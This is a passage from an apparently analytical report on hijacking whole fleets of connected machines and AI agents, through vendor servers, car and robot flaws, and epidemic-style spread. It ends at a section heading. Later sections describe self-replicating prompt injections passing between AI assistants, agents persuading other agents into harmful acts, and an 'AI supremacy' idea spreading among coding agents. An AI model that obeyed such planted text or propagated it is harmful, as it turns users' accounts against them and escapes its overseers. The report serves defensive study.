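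## Takeovers through the vendor's command channel

Carmakers' servers already routinely send real-time commands to private cars, usually one car at a time and at the owner's request. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to make these servers accept an outsider's commands for other people's cars.

### How an order reaches a machine

Suppose an owner taps "unlock" in a phone app. The app sends a request to the carmaker's servers along with a token, a string of characters that the servers issued when the owner logged in and that the app now uses in place of a password. The servers look up whose token it is and check whether that person may unlock this car. If so, they send an order over the mobile phone network to the car's telematics unit, a small computer that handles its outside communications. The unit confirms that the order came from the carmaker and passes it to the door locks.

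The servers must check who is asking (authentication) and what that person may do (authorisation). A service can authenticate people perfectly and still authorise them badly, like a hotel receptionist who checks every guest's passport and then hands over whichever room key the guest names. The car usually can't catch the mistake, because it keeps no list of its own of who may unlock it. Encrypting the order doesn't help either, because encryption only stops outsiders from reading or altering it on its way to the car, after the servers have wrongly approved it.

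Employees send commands through the same servers, with looser limits. A call-centre worker must be able to unlock any customer's car, because any customer might call, and a dealer must be able to connect any newly sold car to its buyer's account. An intruder who breaks into one staff account may therefore gain control of the whole fleet without bypassing any security in the cars.

This is why a weak permission check on the servers matters more than a weak lock on a car. A thief who defeats a lock gets one car and has to travel to the next, but a faulty permission check exposes every car the servers command, including those in other countries. A flaw in the cars themselves can be as serious only if every car has it and an outsider can reach them all remotely, as in the best-known car hack.

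### The 2015 Jeep demonstration

By 2013 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, had taken control of the brakes and steering of a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius. Computerworld reports that they had to plug into a socket inside each car, and critics saw little danger in an attack that needs physical access. In response, they took control of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee remotely, as they describe in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015).

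Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* describes a test drive, reported by Wired in July 2015, in which researchers hacked a Jeep wirelessly through its touch-screen entertainment system. They cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the car ended up in a ditch. According to the FBI's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, the researchers could shut down the engine, disable the brakes and affect the steering at 5–10 mph, and could operate the door locks, turn signals and radio at any speed.

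The attack reached the car directly over the phone carrier's network and needed no approval from a server at Fiat Chrysler, the Jeep's maker, so it didn't misuse the vendor's command channel. It threatened a whole fleet because every car had the same flaw and one phone network connected them.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on one Jeep, which belonged to Miller. He told Computerworld they could easily have done the same to any of hundreds of thousands of others. On 23 July Fiat Chrysler reported the defect to NHTSA and recalled about 1.4 million vehicles from the 2013 to 2015 model years. The company knew of no injuries, complaints or accidents from anyone exploiting the flaw, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles due to hacking vulnerability*.

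The phone carrier provided the quickest protection by blocking the route through its network before the researchers published their paper. The cars still needed new software because an attacker could also reach them by Wi-Fi from within about 100 feet. Owners could install it from a USB drive Fiat Chrysler mailed them, download it themselves or go to a dealer.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that Fiat Chrysler began notifying owners on 25 August 2015 and reported repairing about 75% of the vehicles by April 2016 and almost 99% by July 2017. The carrier closed the long-distance route to all the cars with one change to its own network. Waymo needed 13 days to update its much smaller fleet in 2026.

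### Locks and ignitions, 2022 and 2023

In autumn 2022 the security researcher Sam Curry and some friends were trying out the app for a fleet of electric scooters at the University of Maryland. To their surprise, the horns and headlights of all the scooters came on and stayed on for 15 minutes. They reported this to the maker and spent the next few months looking for similar weaknesses in cars.

Curry, in *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry*, lists what they found at 16 car brands and three suppliers. The results differ enormously in seriousness:

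- **Kia, Honda, Nissan, Infiniti, Acura, Hyundai and Genesis.** The researchers could lock, unlock and locate a car, start and stop its engine and sound its horn, knowing only its identification number or its owner's email address. On Kias they could also watch live pictures from the cameras around the car.
- **Porsche.** They could locate vehicles and send them commands.
- **BMW and Rolls-Royce.** They could use staff applications and look up sales documents. They stopped there and reported the flaw, so what else they could have done is a guess.
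- **Toyota.** They could see the names, contact details and loan status of customers of its finance company, but nothing that controlled a car.

The researchers reached the most vehicles through Spireon, which supplies tracking devices for many makes. They obtained full administrator access to an estimated 15.5 million vehicles and could have unlocked them, started their engines or prevented them from starting. Spireon's customers included police and ambulance services in several large cities.

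This is about eleven times as many vehicles as in the Jeep recall. The case also shows that buying several makes of car gives no protection if they all carry the same supplier's device, just as using several brands of agent gives little protection if they all run on the same model.

Curry's list of findings gives the functions and their reach, but not the number of vehicles the group tested them on. The list doesn't include control of steering or brakes. The Record's *Ferrari, BMW, Rolls Royce, Porsche and more fix vulnerabilities* reports that the companies fixed the flaws.

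### Kia and Subaru, 2024

Curry returned to Kia in 2024 with Neiko Rivera, Justin Rhinehart and Ian Carroll, and they found another weakness, this time in the system that Kia's dealers use. It let an outsider obtain a dealer's powers. *Hacking Kia* reports that the tool they built needed only a car's licence plate and took about 30 seconds to gain control of the car. It worked even if the owner had no active subscription to Kia's online service, and owners received no notice that someone else had gained access.

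The group estimated that the flaw affected nearly every Kia made after 2013, but their table of models shows narrower coverage. They could locate and unlock every version from 2022 to 2025. On many older versions they could only locate the car, and on others, such as several 2018 Fortes, none of the functions worked. Cameras were available on only some models. The group filmed the demonstration on one locked rental car and never released the tool.

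The researchers reported the flaw to Kia on 11 June 2024. Kia replied on 14 August that it had fixed the flaw and was testing the fix, and the researchers published their findings on 26 September. Kia also told them that nobody had exploited the flaw maliciously. Kia had already fixed one set of flaws after the earlier research, so a vendor's fix for one weak check is poor evidence that its other checks are sound.

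Subaru was much quicker. On 20 November 2024, Curry and Shubham Shah got into a website that Subaru's staff used to manage its connected cars. They reported the flaw just before midnight, and by 4 p.m. the next day they could no longer reproduce it. Curry published the details in *Hacking Subaru* in January 2025.

The site let the researchers start, stop, lock, unlock and locate connected Subarus in the United States, Canada and Japan. It also held a year of past locations, accurate to within 5 metres. Curry checked his mother's car and found about 1,600 locations, each recorded when someone started the engine or used a remote command. The researchers then added themselves as users of a friend's car and unlocked it with her permission. She received no notification of either action.

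Curry first tried and failed to get past the checks in Subaru's customer app, where everything "seemed properly secured". The staff site was weaker, although it gave access to far more cars. He suspects that this will be hard to change, because an employee in Texas may routinely look up a stranger's car in California, and an intruder using that employee's account looks much the same.

### From a contractor to the engine, 2025

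The Kia and Subaru flaws gave control of locks and ignition. In October 2025 the security company Kaspersky announced that it had gained deeper access in an audit of a carmaker it did not name. *Grand theft telematics* (2025) describes how weaknesses at a contractor gave the auditors full control of the servers that communicate with all the maker's connected cars. From there they could put modified software on a car's telematics unit and reach its engine and transmission. Kaspersky warned that an attacker could force a gear change or turn off the engine while somebody was driving.

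Of the findings since the Jeep, this is potentially the most dangerous and the least documented. Kaspersky did not say how many cars were exposed or how many were tested, and it did not describe a repair. It is also unclear from the announcement whether the auditors changed gear or stopped an engine in a real car, or concluded from the access they had that they could. Kaspersky sells security products, so it has some interest in making the danger sound large.

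The audit shows how the command channel can give an intruder access to the update channel. A remote command can do only what the carmaker has built in, such as unlocking a door, but an intruder who can replace the software that receives the commands may escape that limit. Spireon's administrator access had the same problem because it included the power to update the tracking devices.

### The DJI Romo vacuum cleaners, 2026

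Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers, then wrote his own app. According to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, he used only the token for his own vacuum, but roughly 7,000 vacuums responded. The servers had accepted him as a customer without properly checking which vacuum was his.

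Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026) reports that the flaw exposed camera feeds, microphones and maps of homes in 24 countries. Azdoufal told The Verge that he had also tested driving and live video with a friend. DJI's portable power stations used the same servers, which brought the total to more than 10,000 devices.

The Verge watched him use this access on 10 February 2026. In nine minutes his laptop listed 6,700 devices and collected over 100,000 of their messages. A journalist gave him the serial number of a colleague's Romo in another country. He could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and it soon transmitted an accurate floor plan of the home. He couldn't drive it, look through its camera or listen through its microphone, because DJI had restricted those functions after he and The Verge contacted the company.

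About half an hour before this demonstration, DJI had told The Verge that it had resolved the issue the previous week. It later said that its first fix, on 8 February, had not reached all its servers. A further update on 10 February covered the rest, and by the next morning Azdoufal had lost access even to his own vacuum. Owners did not have to do anything, but a vendor with many servers has to check that a fix has reached all of them.

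DJI says it found the fault itself in late January, which Azdoufal doubts. He also said other flaws remained after the February fixes, including one that let him view his own camera without its PIN. DJI later promised him $30,000 for one of his discoveries, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes*.

DJI's own account, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, lists three security certifications that the Romo already held. If the Romo had them before February, they did not prevent the fault. A device's certification may mean little for a buyer's safety if nobody has tested the permission checks on the servers behind it.

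Popular Science raises the concern that AI coding tools make it easier for people with less technical knowledge to exploit flaws. Azdoufal is only a partial example, because he is a software engineer. But he isn't a security professional and found the flaw without looking for one, which suggests that some flaws of this kind take little effort to find.

### Reach and actual use

The table groups these cases by the most serious function the researchers could control. "Mass use" means giving orders to a large part of the fleet at about the same time.

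| Functions controlled | Reach | Mass use shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: engine, brakes and steering, some only at low speed | Jeep and related models: about 1.4 million | No; one Jeep |
| Driving: engine and transmission | One unnamed maker: all connected cars, number unpublished | No; number tested unpublished |
| Locks and ignition, plus location | Spireon: an estimated 15.5 million vehicles | No |
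| Locks and ignition, plus location and some cameras | Kia: most recent models, number unpublished | No; shown on a rental car |
| Locks and ignition, plus a year of locations | Subaru: connected cars in three countries, number unpublished | No; shown on consenting owners' cars |
| Cameras, microphones, floor plans and the vacuum's movement | DJI Romo: about 7,000 in 24 countries | Data from 6,700 devices; no mass orders |

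Which function an intruder controls matters at least as much as how many machines the intruder can reach. Cutting the brakes of one moving car can kill people. Disabling the starters of a thousand parked cars would strand their drivers, but it wouldn't fill traffic lanes with stopped cars as in the Manhattan simulation. Curry does not report stopping a car in motion. Disabled starters would do more harm at an ambulance service, because ambulances couldn't leave the garage to reach patients.

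None of these cases involved a robotaxi company. At a robotaxi company, a fault in a staff tool could more easily let an intruder drive the cars, because some companies' staff can already drive them remotely. Tesla limits such driving to 10 mph, but this would protect people from an intruder only if the car itself enforces the limit. An intruder who controlled the staff tool might be able to remove a limit set there.

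Headlines about millions of cars understate how hard it is to go from being able to reach any car to taking over a large number of them. At 30 seconds each, an attacker taking over one Kia at a time could take over 2,880 in a day. Nobody tested how many commands Kia's servers would have carried out at once, how many cars would have had a phone signal, or how soon Kia would have noticed. Curry and Shah did not test all of Subaru's fleet either. Curry concluded after a few searches that the staff site "should have access to pretty much any Subaru".

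The Romo demonstration comes closest to mass use because the servers sent Azdoufal data from thousands of devices without his having to look up each one. He showed that one person could watch a large part of a fleet at once. He did not send commands to thousands of vacuums, and DJI had blocked remote driving by the time The Verge was watching. The only machines known to have all acted on an outsider's command at once were the scooters in Maryland, where it happened by accident.

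Researchers stop short of a mass attack because sending an unexpected order to a million strangers' cars would be illegal and dangerous. The lack of a demonstration is therefore only weak evidence that such an attack would fail. The evidence suggests that several vendors' servers would have accepted an outsider's order for almost any car in a large fleet, but nobody knows how far a mass attack would have got before the vendor stopped it.

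### What the published cases leave out

Researchers usually publish their successes. Curry names 19 companies where his group found flaws but doesn't say how many others they checked without finding any. His failure with Subaru's customer app is on record only because he later got in another way. These cases therefore don't show that most carmakers' servers are open to outsiders.

Tests that include the products that pass are more useful than reports of break-ins for judging how common the problem is. According to The Verge, South Korean government agencies examined robot vacuums in 2025. Of the six brands it names, Dreame, Ecovacs and Narwal had flaws that could let hackers see through the camera or obtain photos, while Samsung, LG and Roborock did well. Six brands are far too few for a reliable rate, and the flaws may not have affected whole fleets.

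The record is also incomplete because criminals and spies don't publish their methods. Most assurances that nobody exploited a flaw come from the vendor, which has an interest in giving them and is often the only one that can see the records. DJI told The Verge that nearly all the suspicious activity came from researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions". The company found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data, but it didn't explain the exceptions.

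Owners could help to detect misuse if vendors told them when somebody used their machines. Suppose that each owner who gets an alert about an unexpected unlock has a 1% chance of reporting it. If an intruder unlocks n cars, then:

Chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each owner independently had a 1% chance of reporting an alert, the chance of at least one report would be 1% for one hijacked car, 63% for a hundred, and more than 99.99% for a thousand. Alerts would therefore expose a mass hijack very quickly even if almost everyone ignored them, but they would help a single victim much less. The owners in the Kia and Subaru demonstrations got no alert.

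None of these investigations found a malicious takeover of a whole fleet. They don't rule one out, because each covers only one or a few companies' systems. There is better evidence of malicious attacks on individual machines. The Verge reports that in 2024 hackers took over Ecovacs vacuums and used them to chase pets and shout racist abuse, but it doesn't give the number of vacuums.

An intruder with access to a whole fleet may want to use only part of it. The SolarWinds intruders hacked only a small fraction of the organisations open to them, probably because spies prefer to go unnoticed. Someone with Subaru's location records might likewise want to follow just one person. Most fleet-wide flaws may harm one victim at a time, and counting stopped cars would not measure that harm.

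### Agents that hold their users' accounts

A personal agent such as Muse works through a similar chain of servers and tokens, with another company, such as an email provider, at the end. When a user connects an email account to an agent, the email provider typically issues a token that lets the agent's vendor read and send that person's mail. The vendor stores the tokens for all its users, and its servers control which requests can use which token. Every request reaches the email provider from the vendor with a valid token, so the provider has little chance of noticing if the vendor's servers use one customer's token for another customer's request.

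A fault like the Romo's would be very serious in a fleet of agents. If the servers recognised a customer but didn't check which agent was theirs, that customer could read other people's mail or give tasks to those people's agents. Support staff may also need to look into a user's agent when a task goes wrong. A tool that lets them open any account would give the same access to an intruder, a dishonest employee, or the vendor itself if it chose to abuse it.

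An agent accepts a much wider range of orders than a car does. The Kia researchers could use about five functions because those were the only ones Kia had built. A carmaker can prevent some of the worst outcomes by leaving steering off the list of remote commands. A personal agent takes requests in ordinary language, so an intruder could ask it to do anything the user has permitted. One agent may also connect accounts that were previously separate, such as private email, a bank card and an employer's files.

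Repair may be harder too. When DJI corrected its servers, Azdoufal could no longer reach the vacuums. But if an intruder had copied the tokens for users' email accounts, the copies would still work after the agent vendor corrected its servers. Somebody would have to cancel the tokens, much as LiteLLM's users had to replace stolen passwords. And while the owner of an unlocked car can lock it again, the intruder would keep any messages already copied.

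Agents have some advantages over cars. A hijacked email account can't directly injure anyone, as a hijacked car can. The model may also refuse a request that looks like fraud, whereas a car's door lock opens on any valid command, although the model can't detect an impostor if the servers present the request as the user's own. Banks and email providers also run checks that the agent's vendor doesn't control, so a bank can block an unusual payment even when the vendor's servers have approved it. No second company checks each command to unlock a private car.

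A person who distrusts an agent can also usually withdraw its access through the email provider, without the vendor's cooperation. Kia's customers had no such option, since cancelling a subscription did not protect the car. Withdrawing access only helps if the person knows that something is wrong, and a single unfamiliar message in a sent folder is easy to miss.

None of the public demonstrations described here tested the servers of a personal-agent service, so the comparison is based on similar design, not a known flaw. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, connects the Romo case to AI systems that companies allow into their data. He cites a survey by the security company Thales, in which 67% of organisations that had suffered cloud attacks named stolen credentials as a leading method of attacking their cloud management systems. This supports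 the idea that tokens and passwords are a common target, but the figure covers cloud services in general, and Thales sells protection for those services.

For work accounts, the employer can often cut off an agent vendor's access for all its staff at once. A large email provider could do the same for every customer of that vendor, as the phone carrier did for the Jeeps in 2015. The provider's cutoff would stop a hijack of email accounts within minutes, but it would also disable the email functions of every agent that was working properly.

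## Attacks that spread between identical units

If robots or software agents share a weakness and can reach each other, an attacker who takes over one can use it to take over a second, then a third. The Slammer worm spread among Windows computers this way. The vendor may struggle to stop such an attack because the hostile commands never pass through its servers.

### When an outbreak grows

Whether the attack dies out or sweeps through the fleet depends mainly on how many others each compromised unit takes over. Call this number R. Suppose a compromised unit contacts k others before somebody repairs or disconnects it. A share s of those have the weakness, and each attempt on a vulnerable unit succeeds with probability b. Early in the outbreak:

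R = k × b × s

If R is above 1, each round of takeovers is larger on average than the one before. If R is below 1, the rounds shrink and the attack dies out.

With k = 10 and b = 0.2, R is 2 if every unit has the weakness. One compromised unit then leads to two more, those lead to four, and the tenth round adds about a thousand. If only 40% of units have the weakness, R is 0.8. The first unit then leads to 0.8 takeovers on average, those lead to 0.64, and the total averages five units, including the first, however large the fleet is.

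Even when R is 2, the attack misses some units, because more and more attempts land on units it already controls. Let z be the share of vulnerable units that it eventually reaches. The average vulnerable unit is then the target of R × z attempts that would succeed, and its chance of facing none is e^(−Rz). This gives:

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

With k = 10 and b = 0.2, the solutions are:

| Share of fleet with the weakness | R | Vulnerable units reached | Whole fleet reached |
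|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 1.6 | 64% | 51% |
| 60% | 1.2 | 31% | 19% |
| 40% | 0.8 | A handful | A handful |

Variety helps much more against a spreading attack than against a bad update. If 40% of a fleet is immune to a bad update, the damage falls by 40%. The same share of units immune to a spreading attack cuts its reach in this example from 80% to 19%, because immune units don't pass the attack on either. Geer's 40% figure, the share of identical computers at which the risk of collapse jumped in simulations, may reflect a threshold of this kind. But the critical share is 1 ÷ (k × b), so it differs from fleet to fleet. With 25 contacts instead of 10, a fleet in which 40% of units had the weakness would have an R of 2.

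The model assumes that any unit is equally likely to contact any other (that the fleet is "well mixed"), that the fleet is large, that attempts succeed or fail independently, and that nobody changes the defences once the outbreak starts. The 80% applies only to outbreaks that take hold. With R at 2, about one in five attacks that start from a single unit dies out by chance.

Real fleets break most of these assumptions. Robots in one warehouse meet each other constantly and never meet robots in another city. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper that applies epidemic models to AI agents, lists repeated contacts, limited capacity and rules on what agents may do among the factors that can shift the threshold. R therefore has to be measured in each deployment and can't be inferred from a model's score on a one-step safety test.

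### Dividing the fleet

Nagaraj and Lee derive the same threshold and the same 80% for agents connected at random. They then split the fleet into equal groups with no connections between them. An attack that starts in one group can't leave it, so with ten groups and R at 2, an outbreak reaches at most about 8% of the fleet.

This limit holds only if the attack starts in one group. If an attacker can start in several groups, the outbreaks add up, and starting in all ten produces the full 80%. Dividing the fleet therefore works best against an attacker who can start in only a few groups.

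Software agents can also persuade each other. One agent may ask another to do something harmful, and the second may comply using its own legitimate permissions, without any break-in. Nagaraj and Lee add the R values for the two routes. If break-ins alone give an R of 0.8 and persuasion alone gives 0.4, neither would sustain an outbreak, but the total is 1.2 and an outbreak could reach nearly a third of the fleet. If persuasion alone had an R of 1.2, an outbreak could reach the same share however finely the vendor had divided the technical network, because the agents could still send each other messages.

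Adding the two numbers is valid only if a persuaded agent can pass on the break-in as well as the persuasion. If it can pass on only the persuasion, the outcome depends on the larger number alone, and the attack in the 0.8 and 0.4 example dies out. Nagaraj and Lee think agents sharing a workspace can usually pass on both, but they offer no measurements.

### Robots and trucks

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in four models of walking robot made by the Chinese company Unitree: the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that the flaw gave an attacker within Bluetooth range complete control of a robot. Makris and Finisterre said an infected robot could automatically find others nearby and take them over, but their published demonstration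 only restarted a robot.

Nobody seems to have counted the robots at risk. The "thousands" in the title of OECD's *Unitree Robot Bluetooth Flaw Exposes Thousands to Remote Takeover* comes from a database entry with AI-generated text.

The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. A year later, Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* relayed a press report that independent researchers had not documented any public patch for the robots' built-in software.

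A hijack may first have spread between robots on stage at a Shanghai conference in late 2025. Activant Capital's *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026) reports that a security team there made a G1 hit a mannequin over the head, and that the takeover then spread to other robots nearby. This is an investment firm's second-hand account, so it is weaker evidence than a researcher's own report.

In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme disclosed new flaws in the G1 robot that again let someone nearby take it over wirelessly. He warned that an intruder could spy through the robot's cameras and microphones or disable its collision detection, which matters in a machine weighing about 90 pounds. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that one compromised G1 could attack another, and that Laflamme tested this on two robots in the same room.

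A test on two robots shows that a transfer can succeed, so b is above zero, but it can't show whether R is above 1, because R also depends on how many vulnerable robots are within range. A G1 alone in a university laboratory has no contacts, while one in a busy warehouse might have dozens.

Unitree responded much better this time. It paid Laflamme $5,000, and in July it changed its servers to check that requests about a robot come from its owner's account. DJI's servers had lacked a similar check. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree's change closed the route to other people's robots. Because the attack had relied partly on Unitree's servers, one change there could protect many robots at once. The flaws inside the robots were harder to fix, and as of 28 August nobody had verified a software release that fixed them.

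In 2024 researchers at Colorado State University took wireless control of an electronic logging device, which records a truck driver's hours, and used it to slow down a moving truck. They also presented a design for an attack that could in theory spread from truck to truck, according to *Keeping industrial vehicles secure in a digital landscape* (McGuirk, 2026). McGuirk mentions neither a response from the device's maker nor a fix. A truck passes many others in a day, so k could be large, but we can't estimate b from a design alone.

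### Text that copies itself

Software agents can pass on an attack even if their program code has no flaw. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts hostile text in something an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent treats it as an instruction. This can happen because a language model receives its user's request and the material it reads as one stream of text and can't reliably tell which parts to obey. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes prompt injection as a growing problem now that AI tools can open people's data in other apps and act for them. The attack can spread if the hostile text also gets the agent to copy it into something another agent will read.

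In 2024, researchers showed in the laboratory that attacks can spread between AI agents. Three Israeli researchers built Morris II, named after a computer worm of 1988. Its text got AI models to repeat it and pass it to other agents, according to Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models*. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* reports that the researchers did not test it on a publicly available email assistant and that nobody had seen it in real use. Lee and Tiwari (2024) demonstrated hostile prompts that copied themselves among agents working as a team.

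More recent experiments use agents closer to real products. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that copied itself from agent to agent over several steps on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. A few contacts per agent can sustain such an attack. If every agent had the weakness and half of all attempts succeeded, an infected agent with five contacts would infect 2.5 others on average (R = 2.5).

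### Assistants that share documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests a harder case for the attacker, in which the agents are not connected to each other. Each simulated person has a private assistant, also running on OpenClaw, and people exchange ordinary documents. One document contains hostile text. An assistant that reads it may store the text in its memory and later include it in a new document, which another person's assistant then reads.

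The researchers tested each of four models twice in each of 36 settings, which had 3 to 12 assistants each. They also tested each model in three larger settings, with 30 assistants and three hostile documents. They counted an assistant as affected if its memory kept the attacker's goal. These goals ranged from a harmless preference for Coca-Cola to repeatedly running software of the attacker's choice.

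| Model | Small settings: average share affected | Small settings: runs that reached a second assistant in the chain | 30 assistants: share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 90–100% |

The shares in the small settings slightly overstate the spread because they include the assistant that received the hostile document, which is a third of the total in a group of three. The larger settings also ran for up to 60 time steps, compared with 10 to 20 in the small ones, so the text had more time to spread.

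In the larger settings, each assistant affected early on passed the text to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. At those rates, with 3 of 30 assistants compromised at the start, the well-mixed model predicts that the text will eventually reach about 57% to 85% of the fleet. The observed reach was somewhat higher, at 60% to 100%, though an exact match would have been surprising with only 30 assistants.

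The outbreaks also grew by about one assistant every two time steps, rather than doubling as the model's did, because assistants did not often come across a hostile document. Those that read one adopted the goal in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on which model they ran on. Individual assistants differed widely from the average R. More than half of those affected did not pass the text on, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transfers.

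Documents can remain infectious for a long time. In one run, a single document led to 22 of the 30 infections over 41 time steps. Clearing an assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak, because the next hostile document can reinfect the assistant. Vendors might do better to screen the few documents that many people read.

### Defences against hostile text

The main attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* required the assistants to contact a server run by the attacker. A vendor could block this version by limiting the addresses that assistants may contact. The researchers also tested a filter that flags stored instructions that seem to come from someone other than the user. It caught every infected memory from the main attack but wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones, a rate that would give users many false alarms. OpenClaw had neither protection by default. Muse also combines memory, file access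 and outside connections, but the researchers did not test Meta's safeguards.

*Mind Viruses* (2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, tested self-spreading ideas and commands in a simulated team of six coding agents and in a chain of paired agents. A simpler defence, a one-paragraph warning added to an agent's standing instructions, cut the spread to almost nothing, according to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026). The researchers then tried more than 150 new versions of the attack against the warning on one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond a single transfer.

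That is encouraging, but 150 attempts may be too few. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, it took 4,002 development runs, with low success early on, to find text that spread well among assistants using GPT-5.6 Luna. Work on another model, Grok 4.6, stopped after 571 runs because of the cost, and the paper cautions that this doesn't make it immune. If the warning does hold up, a vendor could use its central control to add it to every agent's instructions at once.

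In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its automated testing system had found prompt injections that got agents to copy the hostile text into emails, files and messages. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI will train future models to resist these attacks. OpenAI's published examples show one agent copying the text, but don't show it spreading through a chain of agents, and OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools.

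### Evidence from real use

None of these experiments documents a self-spreading attack among real users' agents. In an August 2026 test, the security researcher Håkon Måløy showed hostile text spreading through a real product, Microsoft Copilot for Word. Joos (2026) reports in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* that Copilot copied the text from one document into a new one, which could then spread it further.

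*Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts containing prompt injections within 72 hours on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. According to The Hacker News, *Mind Viruses* reviewed archived Moltbook posts and found several attempts at self-spreading text but no successful transfer between agents. However, a review of public posts can't detect text that spreads through private email or company documents.

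### Whether mixing models helps

Mixing models should reduce the share of vulnerable agents if some of the models resist the attack. The *Mind Viruses* results make this plausible. According to The Hacker News, an idea about AI supremacy took hold in the coding team when the agents ran on DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Qwen 3.5 32B, but not when they ran on GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the chain, Sonnet 4.6 deleted the hostile text and warned its neighbour. But GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible there as Haiku 4.5, so a model that resists in one setting may not resist in another.

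*Share-Borne AI Virus* leaves open whether an attack can spread between different models, because all the assistants in each run used the same model. The researchers also tailored the hostile text to each model, so their main results don't show whether one text would work on several models. Nagaraj and Lee suspect that persuasion carries over between models more easily than a break-in does. A break-in depends on the details of one program, whereas a persuasive request depends on the task, which may be the same for every model.

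*Contagion Networks* (2026) examined how the preferences of a model that judges other agents' work pass along a chain of agents. The preferences faded in all 36 combinations of settings when every agent used the same DeepSeek model, but grew stronger in all 36 when the chain combined different models. This is only weak evidence about hostile text, because preferences are not attacks, but it does show that mixing models doesn't always slow the spread of unwanted behaviour.

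Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models behind over 80% of deployments, so it matters whether the same attack text works on more than one provider's models. Suppose that the three have equal shares, agents everywhere mix freely, and each infected agent contacts ten others, with a 20% chance of infecting each vulnerable one. If the text worked on only one provider's models, R, the average number of agents that each infected agent infects, would be about 0.5, and the outbreak would die out. If it worked on all three, R would be 1.6, and an outbreak could reach half of all agents. Mixing across the market doesn't reduce the risk from contacts within one vendor's fleet, where nearly all the agents may share the weakness.

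## When the vendor or its government is the threat

An intruder has to get past a vendor's checks before giving a fleet orders, but the vendor doesn't, and neither does a government that can tell the vendor what to do. If a carmaker decided to lock every car it had sold, or a ministry ordered it to, the carmaker's servers would accept the command because it came from an authorized sender.

Better security does little to protect against the vendor or its government. A harmful update that the vendor sent on purpose would have a genuine digital signature. The permission checks, records and alerts that might expose an intruder also run on the vendor's servers, so the vendor can switch them off.

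People who worry about a foreign vendor usually claim that the vendor can disable its machines, that its government can force it to, and that its government will one day want to. Engineers can check in a workshop whether a vendor is able to disable a bus, and lawyers can look up whether its government may give it orders. Whether the government ever would is a guess about politics, and the estimated risk depends mostly on that guess. A buyer might reasonably ignore a chance of 1 in 1,000 per year but would be foolish to ignore 1 in 20, and can't determine which estimate is closer by inspecting the bus and its radio link.

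### Two buses inside a mountain

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and Akershus in Norway, tested two electric buses in an isolated space inside a mountain. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes worries that somebody could spy through the cameras and that a supplier could use its software link to interfere with a bus.

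According to Bus-News, the cameras were not a problem because neither bus connects them to the internet. A technician has to plug into the VDL bus to change its software, while Yutong can update its buses over the air and read diagnostic data from them. The Yutong connection uses a Romanian SIM card and reaches the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or leave it unable to run.

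That is a reasonable inference from the access, but Ruter doesn't describe anyone stopping the bus over the link or report any attempt by Yutong to do so. ScandAsia also notes that Yutong has legitimate access to the battery and power systems for maintenance.

Ruter compared a new Chinese bus with an older VDL, which weakens the comparison between the two makers. Manufacturers everywhere have been adding over-the-air updates to their vehicles, so a new VDL might have had them too. The test is therefore good evidence about connected buses in general, but much weaker evidence about Chinese buses in particular.

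Ruter's experts also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other companies use. The provider has since fixed them. Until then, an outsider might also have been able to exploit the update channel, though most of the public discussion treated it as a danger only from Yutong or Beijing.

Ruter kept its more than 100 Yutong buses (Fortune, 2025). The buses' systems are not closely integrated and have a single connection to the outside, so removing the SIM card cuts a bus off at once. Ruter is also adding a delay so it can inspect updates before the buses receive them. It expects this to get harder because the next generation of buses will be more integrated than the current ones, which have roughly the functions of a 2016 car.

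### Yutong's reply, and the inquiries in Denmark and Britain

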